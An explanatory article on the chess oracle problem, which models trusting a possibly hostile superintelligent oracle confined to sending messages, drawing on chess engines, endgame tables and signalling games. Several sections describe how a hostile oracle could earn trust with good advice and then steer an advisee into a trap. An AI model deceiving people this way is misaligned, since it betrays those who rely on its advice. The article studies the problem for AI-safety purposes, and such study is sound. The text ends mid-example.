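# Can advice from a system that knows more than oneself be trusted? The chess oracle problem

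## The example: a chess player advised by an oracle

The chess oracle problem is a thought experiment that asks whether a chess player should follow advice from a machine that plays far better than any human. The player cannot see why the machine's moves are good, and may not know whether its advice is meant to help the player win. Laypeople face a similar question whenever they depend on a doctor or an engineer whose reasoning they cannot follow, and writers on AI safety ask it about future machines that might outthink people in every field. Chess is a convenient small model because each game ends in a clear result and machines that beat every human player already exist.

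*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed version of the problem. A person, the advisee, plays chess against another person. Before the first move, a lottery assigns the advisee one oracle, a machine that can only send messages. The oracle may be friendly, with the goal of making the advisee win, or hostile ("anti-aligned" in the paper), with the goal of making the advisee lose. Either kind plays much better than both people. The advisee knows the odds of the lottery but not its result.

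Miller and colleagues also assume that hostile oracles are common enough for an advisee to do better by always ignoring the advice than by always obeying it. For example, suppose the two players are equally strong, so that the advisee alone would score half the points on average, and suppose that obeying a friendly oracle always wins and obeying a hostile one always loses. The condition then holds whenever the chance of a friendly oracle is below one half. The puzzle is whether a selective policy, taking some suggestions and refusing others, could beat ignoring the oracle altogether.

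The paper proposes an experiment and reports no trained oracles or games. At first, the advisee, the opponent, the friendly oracle and the hostile oracle would all be programs that learn their strategies over millions of games. Humans would later take the role of advisee. Before every move, the oracle would send a message suggesting one or more moves, possibly with reasons. The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong without help, so that any surplus of wins by the advisee measures how much the advice helps. The opponent would train separately and never learn that oracles exist, because people with a powerful AI oracle would probably first ask it about the natural world, not about how to beat a rival who knows they have one. To test whether the advisee uses the advice, the experimenters could make it choose a move before the oracle's message arrives, then let it play only that move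 or one the oracle suggested.

Miller and colleagues are most interested in how low the probability that the oracle is friendly must fall before the advisee stops listening entirely. The chess setup is meant to model taking advice from a superintelligent AI that people might confine to answering questions, so an advisee that stopped listening at 40 per cent would be worse news than one that stopped only at 20. In the workshop version of the paper, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) write that if players cannot make reasonable use of the oracles to improve their chess, the oracle approach to AI safety is less likely to be useful.

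### Where the example came from

The idea of perfect chess is older than this example. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, the computer scientist behind Unix, computed an exact endgame database, which settled an argument about whether anyone could. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* tells this story, along with a parable in which God calculates the "endgame" with all 32 pieces still on the board.

The example's direct predecessor is an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper with three others. *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess* (Häggström, 2007) begins as a review of a book of essays on the nature of mathematics, then uses thought experiments with computer "oracles" to balance the view of mathematics as purely a quest for objective truth. One reader's commentary, *On platonic existence of numbers* (2008), summarizes the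 position as holding that numbers exist independently of people, but that no machine, however advanced, will replace the human way of understanding them. Häggström compared the two subjects again in August 2026, writing in *On chess and mathematics* (Häggström, 2026) that mathematics was only now on the verge of what had happened to chess nearly thirty years before.

The 2020 paper takes its perfect oracle from the 2007 essay and connects it to a separate literature on limiting a dangerous AI to sending messages. Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Häggström, three of its four authors, had already written on that subject.

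Human players tried a version in 2023. A user named Zane called for volunteers in a post titled "Lying to chess players for alignment" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety writers publish. The forum's index of *Chess* posts dates the call to 25 October. Zane organised only two games. *Deception Chess* describes one of them, in which a weak player had three advisers, two of them liars. The player won but misjudged which adviser was honest.

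"The chess oracle problem" refers to a family of related cases, with no canonical text, that put the person being advised at a disadvantage in different ways. In *Playing Chess With the Devil*, the adviser is a non-malicious program that plays perfectly except in a single position, and the human does not know which one. In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson considers how a perfect player could convince anyone else that it plays perfectly.

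### Values, tables, engines and ratings

A finished chess game scores 1 if White wins, 0.5 if it is a draw, and 0 if White loses. The value of an unfinished position is the score the game would end with if both sides played perfectly from there. This value can be found by backward induction, which starts from the finished games and works back to the current position.

In a toy game with three moves left, White chooses A or B, Black replies, and White makes the last move.

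| White's first move | Black's reply | Results White can then choose between | Value after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | c | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 |
| A | d | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | e | 1 or 0.5 | 1 |
| B | f | 0 or 0 | 0 |

On the last move, White picks the better of the two results, which is shown in the right-hand column. One step earlier, Black picks the reply that is worse for White. Both replies to A lead to 0.5, so A is worth 0.5. Black answers B with f, so B is worth 0. White should therefore play A, and the starting position is worth 0.5, a draw. An analyst who overlooked f would conclude that B wins and A only draws.

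The same procedure would work for real chess in principle, since the game is finite. A perfect oracle, as Miller and colleagues define it, knows the value of the position on the board and of every position it can reach with its next move, so it can always find a move that preserves the position's value. The obstacle is the number of positions. Checkers, which researchers have solved, has a search space of about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) puts the number of legal chess positions at around 10⁴⁵. A machine that processed a billion billion positions every second would need some 3 × 10¹⁹ years to visit them all, over two billion times the age of the universe.

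With only a few pieces left, though, the calculation is feasible, and programmers have used it to build endgame tables, databases that list the exact value of every position with, say, six pieces or fewer. Within its range, a table contains no estimates because its values are calculated by backward induction from the final positions. This makes endgame tables the only perfect chess oracles anyone has. The seven-piece tables take up 140 terabytes, and Speelman, in *Silicon-based oracles*, believes that a few eight-piece endings now have tables as well.

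Everywhere else, players turn to engines, the ordinary chess programs. An engine looks some moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Older engines used rules that people had written, such as counting a knight as three pawns. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and developed its own criteria by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, the strongest engine of the day, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Humans had stopped being competitive with engines many years earlier, after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

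Ratings put a number on these gaps. On the Elo scale, the usual one in chess, a player who faces an opponent d points stronger should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Equal players expect 0.5. A deficit of 200 points brings the expectation down to 0.24, and a deficit of 800 brings it down to 0.01. In the mid-2010s, according to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, engines running on laptops had ratings well above 3100, while the best humans struggled to reach 2900. (The comparison is rough, since engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.)

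The same arithmetic can be used to guess the rating of a perfect player, which *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) suggests might be as low as 3600. Suppose that Viswanathan Anand, then world champion with a rating near 2800, would draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player and lose the rest. He would score 0.01 points per game, which puts the perfect player about 800 points above him. The estimate depends entirely on the assumption about the two draws, which nobody can test.

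### Three questions in one

Whether the player can trust the oracle involves three questions: whether the oracle knows the right move, whether it has the same goal as the player, and whether the player can check its advice, or at least use it. Answering yes to one of these tells us very little about the other two.

A knowledgeable adviser with no motive to mislead can still be wrong. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) describes the deciding game of the 2010 world championship match, in which many engines scored Anand's 40th move as a blunder that allowed a draw. Anand had looked eleven moves ahead, to an ending with a king and three pawns on each side, and had correctly seen that it was winning. He won the game and the match. The engines were very strong (the paper remarks that a $50 program of the time could probably have beaten Kasparov), and any spectator could read their verdicts on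 a screen, but they had not searched far enough to judge the move correctly. A higher rating means better moves on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular move is right. This hardly matters most of the time, and *Objectively worse but practically better* (2021) is right that one can treat a top engine's evaluation as the objective truth for practical purposes. But an advisee who does so is relying on a track record, whereas one who uses an endgame table is relying on a completed calculation.

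Two oracles could also both have worked out the whole toy game above and differ only in their goals. The friendly one recommends A and the hostile one recommends B. B looks better to an advisee who has missed reply f, because it seems to lead to a win and A only to a draw. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile oracle to use a similar tactic in a full game, steering towards positions where it can suggest moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. Openly terrible suggestions would give it away. A more skilled hostile oracle is worse for the advisee because it can set deeper traps. An oracle's goal can also differ from the advisee's without being wholly opposed to it. The paper mentions an oracle that cares only about whether the opponent's queen is captured at some point. It would often give the same advice as a friendly oracle, except when capturing the queen meant losing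 the game.

When advice is easy to check, the oracle's motives and competence can become nearly irrelevant. Miller and colleagues describe a task without an opponent, in which the advisee chooses the inputs of a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the advisee can easily compute the output for any inputs the oracle proposes, a hostile oracle can do no worse than waste a little time. Chess advice is seldom so easy to check. The advisee can verify a suggested checkmate in one move, but the merit of a quiet move in the middle of the game may depend on variations that the advisee could not work through in a lifetime.

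An adviser can also know the truth and state it without helping. Speelman retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus of Lydia, who asked an oracle about going to war and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus attacked the Persians and lost his own empire. The prophecy was accurate, but he could not use it because he did not understand which empire it meant. A chess move is less ambiguous than a prophecy, but the advisee may similarly not understand how to follow it up. Perfect endgame play can look weird to humans, and an advisee who does not see the point of a correct move may refuse it, or play it and then make mistakes once the oracle stops advising. Miller and colleagues wonder whether a friendly oracle might therefore suggest only moves whose value the advisee can understand, even when it knows better ones.

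## What perfect knowledge of chess leaves out

A perfect oracle can always find a move that preserves the value of the position, but this is not enough to win a game. Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king. Most queen moves keep the position winning, so a player who looked up only values could keep moving the queen indefinitely without making a mistake or giving checkmate. To make progress, the player also needs a distance, such as the number of moves left until checkmate against the best defence. A player who knows the distance after every possible move can pick one that shortens it each turn, and will win without understanding anything. An explanation, unlike a value or a distance, gives a reason why the move works, which the player could use in another position without the oracle.

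### Endgame tables as oracles

Endgame tables give the outcome of perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it, but no explanation of either. Ken Thompson's early databases covered positions with up to five pieces, including the kings. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day*, they gave both the result and the shortest route to it, and they overturned a centuries-old belief that certain endings were draws.

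Today's tables cover every position with up to seven pieces and some with eight. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess added the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture happens, so programmers could calculate these endings without first calculating all the other eight-piece ones. According to Lichess' announcement, *Op1*, the new tables cover only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The programmer syzygy wrote in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that software now exists that could in principle compute the complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but that this probably won't happen before the end of 2030.

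Even a perfect table does not settle which winning move is best, because there are several ways to measure distance. Lichess describes three. Depth to mate counts the moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion counts the moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion that leaves a simpler win. The third measure counts the moves until the next capture or pawn move, and takes account of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The rule matters a great deal for the longest wins. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a position in the new tables that takes 584 moves to win if the rule is ignored. If an oracle told a tournament player that this position was winning, the claim would be true of chess without the fifty-move rule, but tournament games are played with it.

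The best-known example of a win that nobody can explain has only six pieces: king, rook and knight against king and two knights. Most players had assumed that this ending was a draw. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a win requiring a record 243 moves, counted to the capture that simplifies the ending. Thompson and Peter Karrer later calculated that checkmate from the same position takes 262 moves. (The two measures really do recommend different moves here. At the end of Stiller's solution White captures a knight and mates three moves later, when a rook check would have mated one move sooner.)

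The only winning first move is a quiet king move. The pieces are not in contact and White faces no direct threat. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* quotes Helmut Conrady's comment that "only the chess god Caissa knows why" White must play it. Eleven of White's first 14 moves are the only ones that keep the win, and from move 125 to move 134 White must find ten such moves in a row. For dozens of moves White seems to make no progress, or confines the black knights and then lets them out again. The table gives the correct move at every step, but a reader who replays all 262 moves still has no method to apply to the next position.

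People can sometimes turn a table's contents into explanations that players can use. Nunn (1993), a grandmaster, described how endgame databases could help human players, such as by correcting published theory and letting them explore endings interactively. Between 1992 and 1995 he also published three books based on Thompson's five-piece databases. ChessBase's *Nunn on Understanding Chess Endgames* credits these books with explaining many mysteries in terms people could understand. The explanations were Nunn's own, and he could comment only on moves whose point he could work out.

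Such work has decided at least one game between grandmasters. At the 1992 Linares tournament, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to two bishops against a knight, an ending that Thompson's database had shown to be usually winning. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman studied published computer analysis of the ending during the break and then won. He couldn't consult the database at the board, so it helped him only as much as he could learn from it before play resumed.

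### When the best move is bad advice

Human players often make mistakes in positions that a table lists as draws. In a 1980 team championship game, Louis Roos was two pawns up against Anthony McCarthy in a rook ending, and the new tables show that the position was a draw. According to IRLchess, McCarthy could have held the draw with any of three moves on move 43 but played a different one. Roos then missed the only winning move. McCarthy erred again on move 54 and lost. An almost identical position arose in an Irish club championship in 2016, where both players also made mistakes and the game was drawn.

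World champions do little better. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov had only one drawing move against Anatoly Karpov, a bishop retreat into the corner. Kasparov missed it and lost. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that no other move would have drawn.

Positions of equal value can offer very different chances of winning in practice. Suppose an advisee must choose between two drawing moves. The first leads to a position that no competent opponent could lose, so it scores 0.5. The second forces the opponent to find three exact replies in a row, each of which the opponent finds with probability 0.8. The opponent therefore holds the draw with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the advisee wins after any mistake, the second move scores on average 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1, or about 0.74. An oracle that knew only the values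 of positions would have no reason to prefer the second move.

Miller and colleagues take this argument from Häggström. They describe steering towards positions where the opponent can easily slip as one of the most important skills of top players. This skill can't be derived from the rules of chess, because mathematically these positions all have the same value, 0.5. Some are hard to play only because of how the human mind works, and an oracle would have to learn which ones by playing people or studying their games. Miller and colleagues guess that an advisee who obeyed a perfect oracle lacking this knowledge would win perhaps 99 per cent of games against a world-class opponent, though they add that the figure could as well be 90 or 99.9. Perfect moves alone would therefore miss some wins, and where the figure falls in that range would determine whether psychology is a refinement or a large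 part of good advice.

Strong players sometimes choose an objectively worse move because it works better in practice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that people will sometimes accept a slightly worse position if it is harder for the opponent to handle, and that they simplify when ahead to reduce the risk of a mistake. By contrast, AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it chooses moves as if its opponent were equally capable. *Objectively worse but practically better* notes that commentators at the 2021 world championship had computer evaluations to hand but spent much of the time ignoring them in favour of their own.

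The advisee can make mistakes too, which matters once the advice stops. The oracle in Miller and colleagues' setup sends a message before every move, but players normally study with an engine at home and then play alone. Suppose an oracle can give one last piece of advice. It knows a winning move, but the advisee must follow it with ten exact moves and will find each with probability 0.9. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If any mistake loses the game, the winning move has an expected score of about 0.35, while a simple drawing move would score 0.5. A friendly oracle should then recommend the draw, even though this gives up a theoretical win.

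Programmers have built several chess programs around human error. Maia, a customised version of AlphaZero, predicts human players' moves, and Miller and colleagues note that it has had some success in predicting serious mistakes. An oracle could use such predictions to judge which positions the opponent will misplay and which the advisee will.

LeelaQueenOdds shows how useful it can be to expect mistakes from an opponent. It is a version of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, that starts the game without its queen. Against perfect play that position is almost certainly lost whatever move it makes, so the values of moves under perfect play give it no guidance. Ordinary amateurs can beat Stockfish when it starts without its queen. Leela's developers first adjusted their program to expect weaker replies, which led it to avoid exchanging pieces, and then trained a network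 specially for such games. The resulting program could beat grandmasters. It is unclear how much of the gain came from exploiting weak play and how much from practice with unusual starting positions. The early version played reasonably well without a rook and a knight but badly when missing only one bishop, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

Other researchers built "skill-compatible" chess programs to serve as partners instead of opponents. In the test games, a strong program and a weak one shared a side, and chance decided which of them made each move. Standard engines, designed to find near-perfect moves, made poor partners. Programs trained to allow for the weak partner's mistakes did better in these games but were worse at ordinary chess.

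### Advice the player can understand

An oracle can guard against the follow-up problem by suggesting only moves whose point the advisee can see. A simple version is Miller and colleagues' task in which the advisee chooses inputs to a mathematical function. If the advisee can calculate the output for only some of the inputs, the researchers expect a friendly oracle to search for the best solution among those. The advisee then loses the difference between that solution and the best one overall.

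In chess, the harm done by restricting advice to moves the advisee can understand varies from move to move. Many positions have several moves that preserve the position's value, and if the advisee can understand one of them, the restriction loses nothing against a perfect opponent. In the 262-move ending, it would lose half a point on the first move, because nobody can explain the only winning move. But an advisee who had to continue alone could not realistically have won anyway. The restriction therefore does the most harm when the oracle will be there for the whole game, which is also when the advisee least needs to understand its advice.

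Advice that a player can understand may still come from a hostile oracle, which would also choose moves that seem to make sense. Miller and colleagues suggest only that comprehensibility might be the key to dealing with more powerful oracles if following comprehensible advice turned out to be the best strategy in their experiment. The experiment could just as easily show that hostile oracles deceive players most effectively with advice the players can understand.

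An advisee can learn to understand more, however, so an oracle that taught as well as advised could recommend a wider range of moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the AlphaZero study, provides the best evidence that this is possible. It aimed to find ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and then to teach them to grandmasters.

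They began by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of numbers that one can compare with the network's internal activity in a given position. For each candidate concept they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same step of the rejected one. The constraint means that the concept is at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, pushes most entries to zero and strips out irrelevant detail. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

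This produced many vectors, most of them useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier training version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

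The students were four grandmasters, whom the 2023 preprint names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

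| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which seems to achieve nothing, tempts Black's pawn forward and weakens the squares around Black's king. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After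 seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and correctly explained what it provoked.

Teaching did not always work. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. In the final phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right, since it had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without being shown AlphaZero's answers. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that players at this level do so anyway. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Still, the study gives a reason to think that people can learn at least some of what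 an engine knows beyond human theory, although the students, who were among the best players in the world, missed more than half of the final puzzles.

Commenters on an AI safety forum argued about how much teaching could help a much weaker player. In their extreme example, a beginner reads a chess book of normal length written by God and then plays Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history. One commenter was very confident that Carlsen would still crush the beginner. A book can supply excellent principles, but the reader needs practice to notice when they apply and to decide what to do when they conflict. A rule about which captures are good doesn't help a beginner who fails to notice that a capture is possible. Carlsen would also calculate faster and further.

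The opposing side replied that existing books are a poor guide to how good a chess book could be, because people have put enormous effort into playing chess well and far less into compressing that skill for others. Ideas such as "pressure" and "development" already let an ordinary player judge positions without calculating everything, and a perfect book might contain a hundred more that are just as useful and easy to remember. The sceptic partly conceded after another commenter pointed to research on machine teaching, where carefully chosen examples can greatly speed up learning. The AlphaZero study partly fits this more hopeful view, since its students learned from a handful of examples, but they could already calculate like grandmasters, which the beginner in the argument can't do.

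The book could work without teaching anything if God could predict Carlsen perfectly. Half a page would then be enough, since the beginner would only have to play the listed moves. Without perfect prediction, the list would have to cover Carlsen's possible replies, and their number grows quickly. The sceptic took a well-known opening and used game statistics to estimate how often Black would give the expected reply at each of the first six moves. The estimates ranged from 55 to 100 per cent, and their product was about 20 per cent. So about four times out of five, the game would depart from the list by the sixth move, with most of it still to play, and the beginner would need either real skill or an oracle that could look at the new position.

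## When to follow advice one cannot judge

Suppose a beginner has an oracle that looks at every new position, but the beginner cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. A player with some opinion of each move could adjust how much they trusted the oracle during the game, but the beginner can only decide in advance whether to obey it for the whole game or ignore it.

### The break-even probability

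Let p be the probability that the oracle is friendly. Let w₀ be the advisee's chance of winning alone, wf the chance when obeying a friendly oracle, and wh the chance when obeying a hostile one. (A draw can count as half a win.) An obedient advisee wins with probability p × wf + (1 − p) × wh, which is greater than w₀ whenever

p > (w₀ − wh) / (wf − wh).

The numerator is how much the advisee would lose by obeying a hostile oracle. The denominator is the difference in outcome between obeying a friendly oracle and obeying a hostile one.

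In an even game, w₀ = 0.50. If wf = 0.95 and wh = 0.05, the threshold is 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.50, so the advisee should obey only an oracle that is more likely friendly than not. If the advisee has played badly and now has only a 10 per cent chance of winning (w₀ = 0.10), the threshold drops to 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.06. Even an oracle with a 90 per cent chance of being hostile would then be worth obeying, because the advisee has so little to lose.

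The second calculation assumes that a friendly oracle would still win 95 per cent of the time. That is plausible if the position is merely too hard for the advisee. If the position is bad for any player, so that a friendly oracle would win only 40 per cent of the time and a hostile one never, the threshold is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25.

If following a friendly oracle always wins and following a hostile one always loses, a player should follow the advice when the probability that the oracle is friendly exceeds w₀, the player's expected score alone. Weak players therefore need much less trust in the oracle than strong ones do. Someone rated 800 points below the opponent scores about 0.01 alone, and so should follow an oracle that has a 2 per cent chance of being friendly.

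Miller and colleagues regard this kind of blind obedience as a nuisance, since an advisee with nothing to lose reveals little about how to handle untrustworthy advice. They suggest tracking the advisee's estimate of its own winning chances and comparing it with how often the advice changes its move. They also suggest a version of the board game Go in which the advisee tries to maximise its final score. A hostile oracle could then always lower that score considerably, so blind obedience would rarely be worthwhile.

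In the paper's simplest example, a prize lies behind one of N doors, the oracle knows which, and the advisee may open only one. The chance of winning is w₀ = 1/N without advice, wf = 1 with a friendly oracle's advice and wh = 0 with a hostile one's, so the advice is worth taking whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/N. With 100 doors, the advice is worth taking even if the oracle is 98 per cent likely to be hostile.

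If the chance that the oracle is friendly is below 1/N, a hostile oracle that expects the advisee to avoid the door it names would sometimes name the right one. Suppose there are ten doors and a 4 per cent chance that the oracle is friendly. If a hostile oracle names the prize door one time in 16, the named door hides the prize with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 1/16 = 0.10. Every other door has the same chance, so the advisee gains nothing by obeying or defying the oracle. Defiance is even less useful in chess, where a player who knows that one of thirty legal moves is bad still knows little about which of the others is good.

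### How an oracle could prove that it is friendly

So far p has been fixed. A friendly oracle would like to raise p, but saying that it is friendly will not help, because a hostile oracle would say the same. Miller and colleagues point out that this problem is general, since a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can.

The advisee learns about the oracle's goal only if the two kinds behave differently. Suppose a friendly oracle would send a certain message with probability f and a hostile one with probability h. After receiving the message, the advisee should put the probability of friendliness at

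pf / (pf + (1 − p)h).

If f = h, this equals p. Game theorists call such an outcome pooling. In a separating outcome, each kind sends messages that the other never sends, so the advisee can tell which kind it has.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the standard example of separation, which comes from the economist Michael Spence. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, but they can see how long the applicant studied. The signal works if studying is easier for able people, because they can then study for so long that others would not find it worthwhile to copy them. Miller and colleagues give another example, the perhaps apocryphal story of Scaevola, a Roman caught trying to kill an enemy king. He held his hand in a fire without flinching to show that Rome had plenty of men whom torture would not deter.

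An oracle that only sends messages cannot show good intent by injuring itself. But a hostile oracle wants the advisee to do badly, so giving good advice works against its own goal. Miller and colleagues show how this can distinguish friendly oracles from hostile ones in a game with two rounds. In each round, the oracle suggests one of many doors, and then the advisee opens a door and keeps whatever is behind it. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the others nothing.

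Suppose there are 11 doors and the prizes are worth 10 and 1. An advisee who ignores the oracle opens two doors at random and wins 2 on average. A selective advisee opens the first door the oracle suggests, and follows the second suggestion only if the first door hid the great prize. Otherwise, the advisee opens one of the remaining doors at random. With a friendly oracle, which names the great prize and then the small one, the selective advisee wins 11. The table below shows a hostile oracle's three options, and its last column is for a second version of the game, with a trap.

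| Hostile oracle's first suggestion | Advisee's second door | Average total, no trap | Average total, with trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty door | Random | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| Small prize | Random | 2 | −8 |
| Great prize | The one the oracle suggests | 10 | −90 |

Without a trap, the hostile oracle does best by naming an empty door, even though this reveals that it is hostile. To win the advisee's trust, it would have to give up the great prize, worth 10, and could then use that trust only to keep the advisee from a prize worth 1. Finding the great prize behind the named door therefore proves that the oracle is friendly.

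The selective policy yields 11 with a friendly oracle and 1.1 with a hostile one, so it beats ignoring the oracle once p is above about 0.09. Blindly obeying both suggestions yields 11 and 0 respectively, and beats ignoring the oracle only when p is above 0.18. Between those two values of p, ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it, but being selective is better still. Miller and colleagues set up the same situation for chess, so the door game shows that selective trust can help even someone who cannot judge a suggestion before acting on it. It works because the advisee sees what is behind the first door before choosing the second.

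In the second version, one of the empty doors hides a trap. It does nothing if the advisee opens it first, but the advisee loses 100 by opening it second. A hostile oracle now prefers to give away the great prize, because it can then use the advisee's trust to lead the advisee to the trap. Both kinds of oracle would lead the advisee to the great prize, so finding it is no longer evidence of which kind is advising, and p is unchanged when the second suggestion arrives. The advisee then has 1 to gain and 100 to lose. Following the suggestion would be better than opening a random door only if p were above about 0.89.

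Miller and colleagues conclude that this version has no separating outcome, since a hostile oracle would copy anything that earned a friendly one trust and then name the trap. That holds only if the advisee cannot recognise the trap after opening it harmlessly. Otherwise, a friendly oracle can distinguish itself by naming the trap first and the great prize second. A hostile oracle would not copy this, because it would give up its only serious means of doing harm. With the trap gone, the advisee cannot end up below 0, whereas if a hostile oracle gives itself away, the advisee still loses 8.9 on average.

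In both versions, good advice earns trust only if a hostile adviser could not later make up what it lost by giving it. A hostile oracle loses about 10 by helping someone win the great prize. That loss is too large to accept for the chance to withhold a prize worth 1, but worth accepting if the same trust lets the oracle do 100 worth of damage.

Chess is closer to the version with the trap. A hostile oracle can suggest thirty excellent moves and then one that allows checkmate, and the game scores 0 just as if every suggestion had been bad. Early good moves hardly hurt its chances of making the advisee lose unless they lead to a position that the advisee can easily win without help, a risk that Miller and colleagues also mention. If the advisee would now win alone nine times out of ten, the threshold with the earlier figures for wf and wh rises to 0.94, and the advisee should probably stop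 listening. A hostile oracle therefore has to suggest the losing move before the advantage grows that large. Even a completed win is little evidence that the oracle is honest if a more important game will follow.

### Advisers whose goals partly differ

Economists study a similar problem under the name cheap talk, meaning messages that affect the sender and the listener only through what the listener does in response. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives two conditions that must hold for such messages to be informative. First, different kinds of sender must want the listener to do different things. An oracle's claim to be friendly fails this condition because both kinds of oracle want the advisee to trust them, just as every job applicant wants the higher wage. Second, the sender and the listener must have some interest in common.

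An oracle and its advisee may fail to communicate even when their interests are identical. If the advisee ignores every message, the oracle has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the advisee is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of this kind, which economists call a babbling equilibrium.

An adviser whose interests partly match the advisee's can be believable as long as it stays vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how vague it has to be. In a chess version of their model, the right amount of risk to take in a position is a number t between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only the oracle knows t. The advisee wants to take exactly that much risk, and the loss from any error is the square of the error. The oracle enjoys exciting games and would like the advisee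 to take t + b. Both know b.

The advisee cannot rely on precise advice. If the advisee believed the number it heard, the oracle would exaggerate by b. An advisee who knew this would subtract b, and the oracle would then exaggerate more.

But the oracle can honestly say "low" or "high". With b = 0.1, let "low" mean that t is below 0.3 and "high" that it is above. The advisee's best response is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When t is exactly 0.3, the oracle wants the advisee to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so either message suits it equally well. It prefers to send "low" when t is smaller and "high" when t is larger. It therefore has no reason to lie, and the advisee's average squared error falls from 0.083 without advice to 0.031.

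Sobel and Crawford proved that all communication in their model consists of the sender reporting which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives that when all values are equally likely, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the bias. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two ranges, and a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven. At 0.25 or more, there is only one range, so the oracle can tell the advisee nothing.

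The result depends on the advisee knowing the direction and size of the bias. An advisee who knew that an oracle aimed only to capture the opponent's queen, as in the example from Miller and colleagues, could get some use from its advice. If the advisee did not know the oracle's goal, this model would offer no way to interpret the messages.

Wolitzky notes that when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium leaves both sides as well off as babbling would. A single chess game meets this condition if the oracle is hostile and the advisee knows it. In the ten-door example, too, the hostile oracle named the right door just often enough to make its advice worthless.

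### An enemy that tells the truth for a while

Sobel's second condition seems to rule out useful communication with an enemy, though his slides add the word "naively". An enemy may have good reason to tell the truth if the listener does not know that it is an enemy. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and an enemy may at some point gain by using that credibility to deceive.

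A two-round game shows the mechanism. In each round the advisee faces a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, wins the stake for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one. The oracle is friendly with probability 0.6 and, if friendly, always tells the truth. The stakes are 1 in the first round and 10 in the second.

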